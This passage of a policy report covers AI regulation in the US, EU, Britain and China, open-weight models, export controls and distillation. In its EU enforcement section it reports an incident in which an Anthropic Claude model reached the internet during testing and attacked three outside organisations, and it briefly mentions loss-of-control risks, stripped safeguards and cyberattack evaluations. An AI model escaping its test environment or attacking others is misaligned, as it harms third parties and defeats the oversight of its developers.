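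Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to move forward. The Democrats' seven gains would take them from 47 seats to 54 if they lost none of their own, so a frontier AI law would need at least six Republican senators. In practice it would also need Trump's consent, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber and the Democrats' projected majorities fall short of that.

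Some Republicans want to regulate AI. Senator John Kennedy prepared a bill in September to require a "kill switch" for AI, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill, but neither had a date for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee responsible for much of technology policy, also supports a kill switch (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Trump's position is the main uncertainty. He has signed nothing that requires developers to do safety tests, but his task force already asks them for outside audits, so a bill based on audits may have a better chance than one that requires a licence.

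States may act before the federal government. In November a report commissioned by Newsom proposed letting California order emergency shutdowns and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the proposals from January. Companies would then face the most demanding state proposal since SB 1047, with no federal law to override it.

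## Does industry shape AI rules in Europe and China as well?

Neither Europe nor China has anything like the American super PAC, so comparing them with the United States helps show how much industry influence depends on election money. In the EU, companies and the governments backing them won exemptions and delays, but the EU kept binding duties on developers of the most capable models. Britain promised an AI law but did not pass one. The Chinese state can overrule any company, yet it has softened rules that might have held its developers back.

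### The 2023 fight over general-purpose models

The European Commission's original AI Act proposal, from April 2021, regulated AI by its intended use. Software that sorts job applications, for example, would count as high-risk, and its provider would have to test and document it. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme well because they have no single intended use. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not high-risk in itself. Under that reading, most duties would fall on the companies building products on the model. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the models themselves.

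The Parliament then had to agree a text with the member states. At a meeting on 9 November 2023, Germany, France and Italy suddenly turned against regulating foundation models. *AI Act at risk* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, attributes the reversal to pressure from national AI companies and reports that the meeting ended two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

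The companies were Mistral, a Paris startup founded that year, and Aleph Alpha of Heidelberg. Germany's government championed Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch, according to Fortune (2023). Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, led Mistral's lobbying. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports his warning that the Act could kill Mistral because European startups could not afford to comply.

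The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Verfassungsblog (2023), a German legal blog, interpreted this as lofty principles that nobody would check. The proposal would have imposed no penalties at first, according to a Euractiv report republished by the Business and Human Rights Centre (2023). The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, not in the technology.

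That description fits hiring software, which does harm only when an employer uses it badly, but it poorly describes a model that can break into networks, because an attacker will not comply with rules for applications. Exempting the models would also have shifted work onto the companies that build products with them, many of which are smaller than OpenAI.

Negotiators settled the text in December 2023 after three days of talks. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes the outcome as a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and summarise its training data, and providers of models posing systemic risk have the further duties described earlier. France, Germany and Italy therefore did not get the self-regulation they had sought.

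They had more success with exemptions. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) attributes the Act's open-source exceptions largely to their pressure, and these suited Mistral, which had released the weights of its first models. The threshold of 10^25 operations also seemed to cover few models at the time besides OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini. Chatham House's claim that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the requirements is right about the details but not about their main demand.

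The case for protecting European champions soon looked weaker. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. By the end of that year, Aleph Alpha had largely stopped competing to build large general models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice explains how providers can meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from about a thousand participants, including the developers, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that providers of the most capable models should assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Three of these resemble the dangers Anthropic later named in its proposal for US law.

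OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Chatham House calls the code non-binding and "vulnerable to geopolitical pressure". But the duties it covers are legally binding, so a company that doesn't sign must still find another way to show the regulator that it complies.

That same month, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause of the Act, covering both general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The Commission refused, and the duties on general-purpose models began on schedule on 2 August 2025. But in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses.

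### What the simplification package changed

The delay became law in the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. The table's main source is White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing | Duties from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Duties from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
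| Machine-readable marks on AI output | From 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure it | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Simpler paperwork and lower penalties | Small and medium-sized companies | Somewhat larger companies too |
| AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | No specific ban | Ban |
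| General-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Same dates; wider powers for the regulator |

The package weakened the literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. The reference site *Digital Omnibus on AI* is therefore nearly, but not entirely, right to conclude that the package rolled back nothing already in force. The package also narrows the definition of a "safety component", so fewer products will count as high-risk.

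The official reason for the delay, given in the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time, which had made compliance harder than expected. Most member states were indeed late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their single contact point for enforcement, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

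Campaigners blame lobbying. LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), produced with Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops came from companies and nine from civil society. It also finds that the wider package, which covers data protection as well as AI, closely follows the technology industry's requests. The attendance figures do not show that officials would have decided differently if they had heard from other people. Lobbying and the late standards also overlap as explanations, because company employees fill many of the seats on the committees that were late with them.

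The companies asked for a two-year delay to all the rules and got 12 to 16 months for those on high-risk uses. The EU postponed the rules on use, which Koonin considers workable, and kept the rules on models, which he doubts any jurisdiction can make effective alone. One likely reason is that the rules on use affect thousands of European manufacturers, banks and hospitals, while the strictest rules on models affect a handful of mostly American developers. Lindblom's theory would predict that governments take more care over domestic investment.

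### How the EU has used its powers since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order changes and restrict a model's sale. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of third-quarter revenue alone would be about $510 million. Refusing to answer a request for information can also lead to a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

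The office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These steps could matter because the EU had no better information about July's events than anyone else. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

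That break-in is now part of the first real test of the Act, along with a similar incident at Anthropic, whose Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The office found them insufficient and issued formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

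The companies could plausibly argue that the Act's research exemption covers both incidents, because they happened during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe it could still treat the incidents as failures to assess risk. The outcome may depend on whether the models were already on sale.

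By 6 December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined anyone. It was still assessing the replies, and Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to begin in December or January. Four months is a short time for a regulator, so the lack of fines is weak evidence of industry influence.

### What the Brussels lobbying figures measure

The digital industry spent €97 million on lobbying the EU in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compiled these totals from the EU's transparency register, where organisations declare their own spending. The two groups' 2026 figure of €73 million is not comparable with these totals because it covers only the 23 technology companies and associations that declared at least €1 million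 each. Amazon declared €9 million, Apple €8 million and Microsoft €7 million. Meta declared €10 million, which is less than it spends on federal lobbying in Washington every six months.

These numbers are rougher than their American equivalents. The register is voluntary, and companies report their spending as a range, from which the campaigners take the lower end. The totals cover lobbying on all subjects, although AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). The campaigners stress under-reporting, but their 2025 complaints to the register about suspicious entries from all industries led to corrections that removed about €45 million of declared spending and added only €2.5 million.

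The register would also not have recorded much of the most effective lobbying in this history, because Mistral and Aleph Alpha lobbied ministers in Paris and Berlin, who then negotiated in Brussels on behalf of their governments.

### Pressure from Washington

American companies can also ask their own government to press the EU. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that the company would seek President Trump's help when it felt EU rules discriminated against it. LobbyControl reports that a week later Mark Zuckerberg lobbied US senators about the EU's digital laws. The US government wrote to the Commission in April, objecting to the draft Code of Practice, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought targeted American companies.

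The clearest sign that such pressure works is that in March 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, postponed a €1 billion fine on Google under a separate law, the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid US retaliation. Chatham House lists fear of a US backlash, industry pressure and a wish for growth among the reasons the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness.

The AI Act's record is mixed. The EU did not delay the rules on general-purpose models, to which Washington objected most directly. The first two companies questioned about specific incidents are both American. A tariff threat might still affect whether the Commission fines them, though officials would be unlikely to give that as their reason.

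### Britain's missing bill

Before winning the 2024 election, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in its first legislative programme but introduced no bill. In January 2025 it adopted a plan to use AI for economic growth, and the next month it declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. Ministers reportedly held back the bill to stay close to the Trump administration.

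In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, and American companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain. The British government would have had reason not to publish a bill aimed at the same companies in that period. Another obstacle was a copyright dispute between AI developers and the creative industries. Ministers considered covering both AI regulation and copyright in a single large bill, which made it slower to write.

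The restraint did not secure lasting goodwill from the United States, which paused the deal in December 2025 because of disagreements over Britain's digital services tax and food standards. Britain still has a public institute that tests frontier models, but it needs the developers' consent, which gives ministers another reason not to quarrel with them.

### China's approval system and what it tests

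China already requires official approval before a company launches an AI service, a requirement that American bills only propose. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the Chinese public. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Provincial officials review the application and can test the model with their own questions before the regulator's central office decides. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025.

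A technical document published in 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, shows what the assessment measures. It lists 31 risks in five groups: breaches of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The provider then runs three tests:

- It draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
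- It draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It draws at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The last test prevents a provider from passing with a model that avoids politics altogether.

All three tests judge what a model says, not whether it can find a flaw in a power company's software or help design a pathogen. The 2024 document told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and systems that deceive people or copy themselves, but it set no test or pass mark for them. A model can therefore satisfy the censors and still be dangerous. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that an evaluation by the US and British governments found that the safeguards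 of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits.

The Chinese government could nevertheless add such tests more easily than most, because it already has an approval process. It would still have to decide what to do about models outside that process, such as those that companies use internally or release as weights. Under Chinese regulations, officials are supposed to emphasise development and security equally, but Webster argues that Beijing has not settled how to balance the two.

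### How Chinese companies influence the state

China's 2023 rules are the best evidence of company influence. The April draft required training data and output to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could have guaranteed, and gave providers three months to retrain a model that produced forbidden content. Companies and academics objected during the public consultation. The July version, which economic ministries issued jointly with the internet regulator, required only effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the three-month deadline and exempted developers that did not serve the public. But China's economy was weak and its developers were behind OpenAI, so officials had their own reasons to loosen the rules.

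Chinese companies also help write technical standards, and their founders sometimes meet China's leaders. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, attended a meeting between Xi Jinping and business leaders in February 2025. Investors backed by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put money into the developer Zhipu AI in 2025, and a city that owns part of a developer loses money if a rule delays its products. State bodies also hold 1% stakes in subsidiaries of ByteDance and Alibaba, and such stakes can give them a board seat and a say over content.

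This dependence limits how a company can argue. In 2020, regulators stopped Ant Group's stock market launch days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them. A Chinese developer is safer arguing that a lighter rule would serve national goals, such as catching up with the United States. China has no public lobbying register and its press rarely reports such disputes, so outsiders mainly see how a rule changed between the draft and the final text.

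### Influence without campaign money

| | United States | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on frontier models | State laws; federal testing is voluntary | Yes, with fines | No dedicated law | Approval of public services, mainly for content |
| Main routes of influence | Lobbying, election spending, former industry staff in government | National governments, consultations, standards, US pressure | Investment and trade | Consultations, standards, state investors |
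| Clearest gain for companies | Veto of SB 1047 | Delay for high-risk uses | No bill | Softer rules in 2023 |
| Clearest limit on their influence | Senate vote against preemption | Duties on models survived | Public testing institute | State can block any service |

France has banned companies from giving money to parties and candidates since 1995, yet its government took up Mistral's case against the AI Act. Mistral could offer France a chance to have a leading AI company of its own. Developers in all four places can make a version of that argument. European and Chinese companies point to American competitors, and American companies point to Chinese ones. The argument is easy to make and works best on officials who already believe it.

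Governments everywhere also depend on companies for technical knowledge, because many of the people who know how to write standards, codes of practice and test questions are company employees. The EU has gone furthest towards reducing this dependence, because its AI Office can demand documents that American federal officials can mostly only request.

Election spending also threatens the careers of individual legislators. Companies have less need for this pressure in the EU and China if they can persuade a ministry, because ministers and officials there decide more of the rules' text in private.

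## Can a country limit a model that anyone can download from abroad?

Rules like those in California and the EU depend on a regulator being able to find and fine a developer. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so people in other countries can download them and never deal with the developer. A government can make such a model harder to find, rent or sell within its borders, but that mostly affects people who obey the law. It can do little about an attacker who already has a copy.

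### Why nobody can take back published weights

Thousands of people may download a popular model within hours of its release, and their copies still work if the developer deletes the original. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, stresses that this loss of control is permanent. The developer cannot withdraw the copies or strengthen their safeguards.

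Users can remove the safeguards trained into a downloaded model, and these safeguards barely hindered AISI's tests of recent open-weight models. People also get around the safeguards on hosted models, but the provider can notice and respond.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The best public estimate of the capability lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a closed one, comes from AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI gave open and closed models five attempts at each of the same 70 tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert with ten years' experience. It then paired each open model with a closed one that had a similar success rate and counted the months between their release dates. By this measure, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind.

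AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks.

| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, open models released January to September 2025 | Internal cybersecurity tests | 6 to 10 months |
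| AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, December 2025 | External data | 4 to 8 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | 70 short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, GLM-5.2, mid-2026 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Webster, August 2026 | Prevailing opinion in Silicon Valley | About 6 months |

AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But its comparison covers closed models only up to February 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured, and open-weight developers may take longer to match those.

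In a later test, British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine and measured how far it got towards exploiting each one. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Mythos was less than five months old at the time, so the result is still consistent with a seven-month lag.

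### How widely do people use Chinese open-weight models?

People outside China use these models widely, though nobody has a good count. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, found that Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, more than of any other model family. China also leads the United States in downloads from the site, according to Just Security.

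Neither figure measures the number of users. A company can download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while an automated system may download the same file thousands of times. Many altered versions probably have hardly any users. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) ask policymakers, before they act, to study how people deploy the models. That still seems to be good advice.

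### What a delay buys

A developer that withholds a dangerous ability delays an attacker only until an open-weight model catches up. If it withholds the model for *w* months and the lag is *L* months, then:

delay = the smaller of *w* and *L*

If downloadable foreign models lag a country's best models by eight months, withholding a new model for three months delays access to its capabilities by three months, and withholding it for a year delays access by about eight. If the lag is four months, withholding the model for a year delays access by only four.

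The delay is worth having if defenders can use the model to finish their repairs before it ends. Security researchers commonly give a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details, so eight months is enough to repair many flaws and distribute the updates. Anthropic at first limited Mythos to organisations it trusted so that they could do this work. Replacing a cryptographic standard across the internet would take longer than eight months, as would updating hospital equipment that nobody has maintained for years. Dario Amodei expects that preparing a defence against a new pathogen would take several years even in the best case.

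If defenders get each new model first and open models lag by *L* months, defenders keep an *L*-month lead over users of open models for as long as that lag lasts. The lag appears to have fallen since 2025, which would shorten the defenders' lead for every future model.

Price also matters once an ability is public. A full attempt at AISI's network attack cost about $85 with the Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Claude.

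### Levers that remain

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering hosting platforms to remove the weights | People who download from well-known sites | Anyone with a copy, or with access to a foreign site |
| Forbidding cloud providers to run the model | People who rent chips or buy access to the model | Owners of suitable hardware, customers of foreign clouds |
| Removing apps from app stores | Phone users of the developer's own chatbot | Everyone who runs the weights |
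| Excluding the model from public procurement | Government agencies and their contractors | Private users and attackers |
| Sanctions on the developer | The developer, its suppliers and perhaps its business customers | People who download the weights for free |
| Pressure before release | The developer, directly or through its government | Developers whose governments refuse to help, and thieves |

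Once a model has been published, rules for cloud providers are probably the most effective way to limit its use. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes seven of them. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware, so most people rent it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes restricting openness, also argues that the companies that provide access are a better target for policy than the models. But cloud providers would have to know what each customer was running, and privacy is one reason people choose open weights. Smaller models also fit on a single chip, so their users may not need a cloud provider.

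Removing an app from app stores does not block access to the underlying model. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores in January 2025, when Italy's data protection authority was acting against the company, but Italians could still download the weights. Procurement bans, such as Australia's ban on DeepSeek on government devices the following month, protect official data but do not stop an attacker from using the model.

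The usual American sanction is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said in July 2026 that the Trump administration was certain to add some Chinese technology companies. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, was added in January 2025, but it still produced the most capable open-weight model for hacking that AISI had tested by mid-2026. The listing may have slowed Z.ai by making American chips harder to get, but it didn't stop anyone from downloading the model.

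In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only if they work before developers publish the weights and lose control of them, or if they affect something that users of the weights still need, such as chips. Controls on hosted models do neither. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department required a licence for foreigners to use two of Anthropic's hosted models. The next day, as Lawfare pointed out, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

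Of the measures in the table, only pressure before release could keep a model from an attacker altogether. For a Chinese model, that would mean persuading the company or its government.

### US export law and published weights

Like the Wassenaar list, American export rules generally exempt published software and technology. A January 2025 rule extended export controls to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but it excluded open-weight models, according to the law firm King & Spalding. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

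The Biden and Trump administrations both decided against restricting open weights. In July 2024, a Commerce Department agency compared the risks of open weights with those of the tools people already had. It concluded that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time" but should keep watching for new risks, according to Akin's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wanted the United States to export open models rather than ban them.

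The U.S. government could narrow the export-control exemption for published material, as it already has for some encryption software. That would mainly restrain American developers, though, because a company that uploads its weights from China is not exporting them from the United States. To keep a foreign model out, the government would need a different power, such as the one the Commerce Department used in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, but free downloads are harder to ban than sales.

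### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

The US government has tried to stop the spread of free software before. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. American law then treated strong encryption as a munition that required an export licence, but copies of PGP soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which they could legally export, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

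Meanwhile the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued for the right to publish his own encryption program. Federal judges agreed with him in 1996 and 1999 that source code was speech and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication that US courts rarely allow. The appeals court withdrew the 1999 ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and the Supreme Court never decided the question.

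The controls on encryption also did lasting damage. To obtain licences, companies had shipped deliberately weakened encryption to foreign customers. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted it and that attackers could exploit this.

The history of encryption is a good guide to what happens once a file is public, but a weaker one to whether a government can prevent publication. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a published paper, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, which very few organisations have. Encryption also mainly protects its users, while a model that finds security flaws helps both attackers and defenders.

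### Are model weights speech?

In *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, Rozenshtein (2024) distinguishes weights from the source code in Bernstein's case. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights mostly serve as instructions for a machine, and they contain too many numbers for a person to learn much by reading them.

It is unclear whether the US government could require a licence for publishing weights. Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment, which protects free speech, probably does not cover weights, but they still classify limits on open release as a prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme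 Court required licensing bodies to decide quickly, justify any refusal and allow prompt court review. An AI regulator could meet those conditions if it had enough staff to test a model within weeks.

A US ban on downloading foreign models might violate the First Amendment. In 1965, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to Americans who asked for it. Americans may therefore have a right to receive foreign model weights, if weights count as speech at all.

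### The industry letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), against "premature restrictions" on open models. It appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

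The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and give defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They concede that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace.

Many of the signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, cloud companies rent out those chips, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups that save money by using free models. The firm's ally, the American Innovators Network, signed separately, so the number of signatories somewhat overstates how many are independent. Anthropic's refusal to sign also suits its business, since cheap open models compete with Claude. OpenAI and Google signed even though they face the same competition.

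The economic case is strong. Open models also let a hospital keep patient data on its own computers, and AISI needs access to weights for some of its safety research. The security case is more mixed. The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which volunteers inspect and repair, but researchers can't read weights the way they read code, and repairing a model doesn't fix the copies that attackers hold. The argument about defenders is better, particularly for small organisations and foreign ones that a closed developer might not trust with its strongest model.

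Amodei replied in a post for Anthropic that the company had never sought a ban on open weights. He wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop "industrial-scale distillation" and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also opposes banning American use of Chinese models because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses" (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*). That seems right, and the same argument applies to procurement bans and app removals.

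### Distillation

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, is one reason Chinese developers can catch up cheaply. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) attribute China's lower training costs partly to distillation and more efficient model designs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude.

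The letter's signatories call distillation a widely used technique and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reads this as a rejection of the charge that Kimi rests on stolen material. But the letter does not mention Kimi, and its signatories accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern. The two sides therefore agree that some distillation is wrong. They disagree about which kinds are, and about whether existing contracts and laws are enough to stop them. It is clearly acceptable for a developer to distil its own large model into a small one. Collecting a model's outputs on a large scale through fake accounts is harder to defend, but a provider can't easily distinguish it from heavy ordinary use.

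This dispute also affects the lag. A distilled model can learn only from the answers the original gives. If a developer reserves its strongest hacking abilities for vetted users, other companies have fewer answers that show those abilities to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did badly at exploiting flaws. If so, withholding an ability both delays its release and slows copying, though the evidence for this is still thin.

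### Testing models that anyone can download

Supporters of testing want open-weight models to pass the same checks as closed ones. Tech Policy Press published an argument for including them in the US government's risk review, which had left them out after an industry campaign. One objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards. People can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, according to the article, and this is no reason to leave either kind out. A better answer is that the tests should measure what an open model can do without its safeguards, because some users will remove them.

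Testing before release is more valuable for an open model because the model can't be recalled afterward. But a government can require such testing only from developers under its jurisdiction. It has to test foreign models after their release, as the British and American institutes do, and can then use a bad result to warn defenders. The article accepts that a review must be backed by a ban, and that many people think such a ban is impossible to enforce. A ban covering only large cloud providers would be easier to enforce, but it would leave out the users described above.

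### Will Beijing restrict its own developers?

The Chinese government can stop a release before anyone has a copy, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the models published so far an unacceptable risk. Open releases have won Chinese companies attention, investment and influence abroad, and put pressure on American rivals' prices. They also let a company with too few chips rely on others to run its models for users. Officials may also think they have time, because if American models are about six months ahead, any new danger should appear in the United States first.

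But since the summer there have been signs that China's approach to open models may be changing. In July Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, including by barring public release (The Wire China, 2026). Nine days later Xi Jinping publicly called for openness in AI. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a policy that reconciles the two, in which basic models remain free, frontier models undergo a security review and the most sensitive ones stay in China.

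On 16 October, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive state data, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would also ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code but only restrict exports of technology that finds vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The drafters of the Wassenaar list struggled with a similar distinction, and a general-purpose model may be able to do both.

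According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts both technology that is already public and foreign access to hosted models, and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. This suggests that a company might need a licence to publish a new frontier model but not to leave an old one online. The consultation closed on 15 November.

*A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats the draft as a possible turn away from China's long support for open models, which would affect countries that hoped to build their own AI on them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is not closing the supply now but is making clear that it can. The exemptions fit this milder reading better.

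Companies may also stop publishing model weights for commercial reasons. Some Chinese developers have begun to keep their newest weights private, partly because they cannot afford to give away expensive models, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. Alibaba sold the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only as a hosted model, then published weights again with Qwen 3.8 and sought a share of the revenue from other companies that host it. Because Alibaba changed course within a year, a single closed release is weak evidence that a company has stopped publishing weights for good.

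If China did restrict its best models, criminals and terrorists everywhere would lose a source of new capabilities, which is more than the US could achieve by banning downloads. But the Chinese state would still have the models, so the restriction would not reassure a US government that mainly fears China.

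## What happened when the United States restricted chips and hosted models?

American companies design the best AI chips and host the most capable models, so the US government has more control over both than over files that people download from abroad. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the government relented 18 days later. The United States has also restricted chip sales to China since 2022, and specialists still disagree about whether this slowed Chinese developers or led them to manage without American chips.

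### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defence. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source close to the company, that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials did not object.

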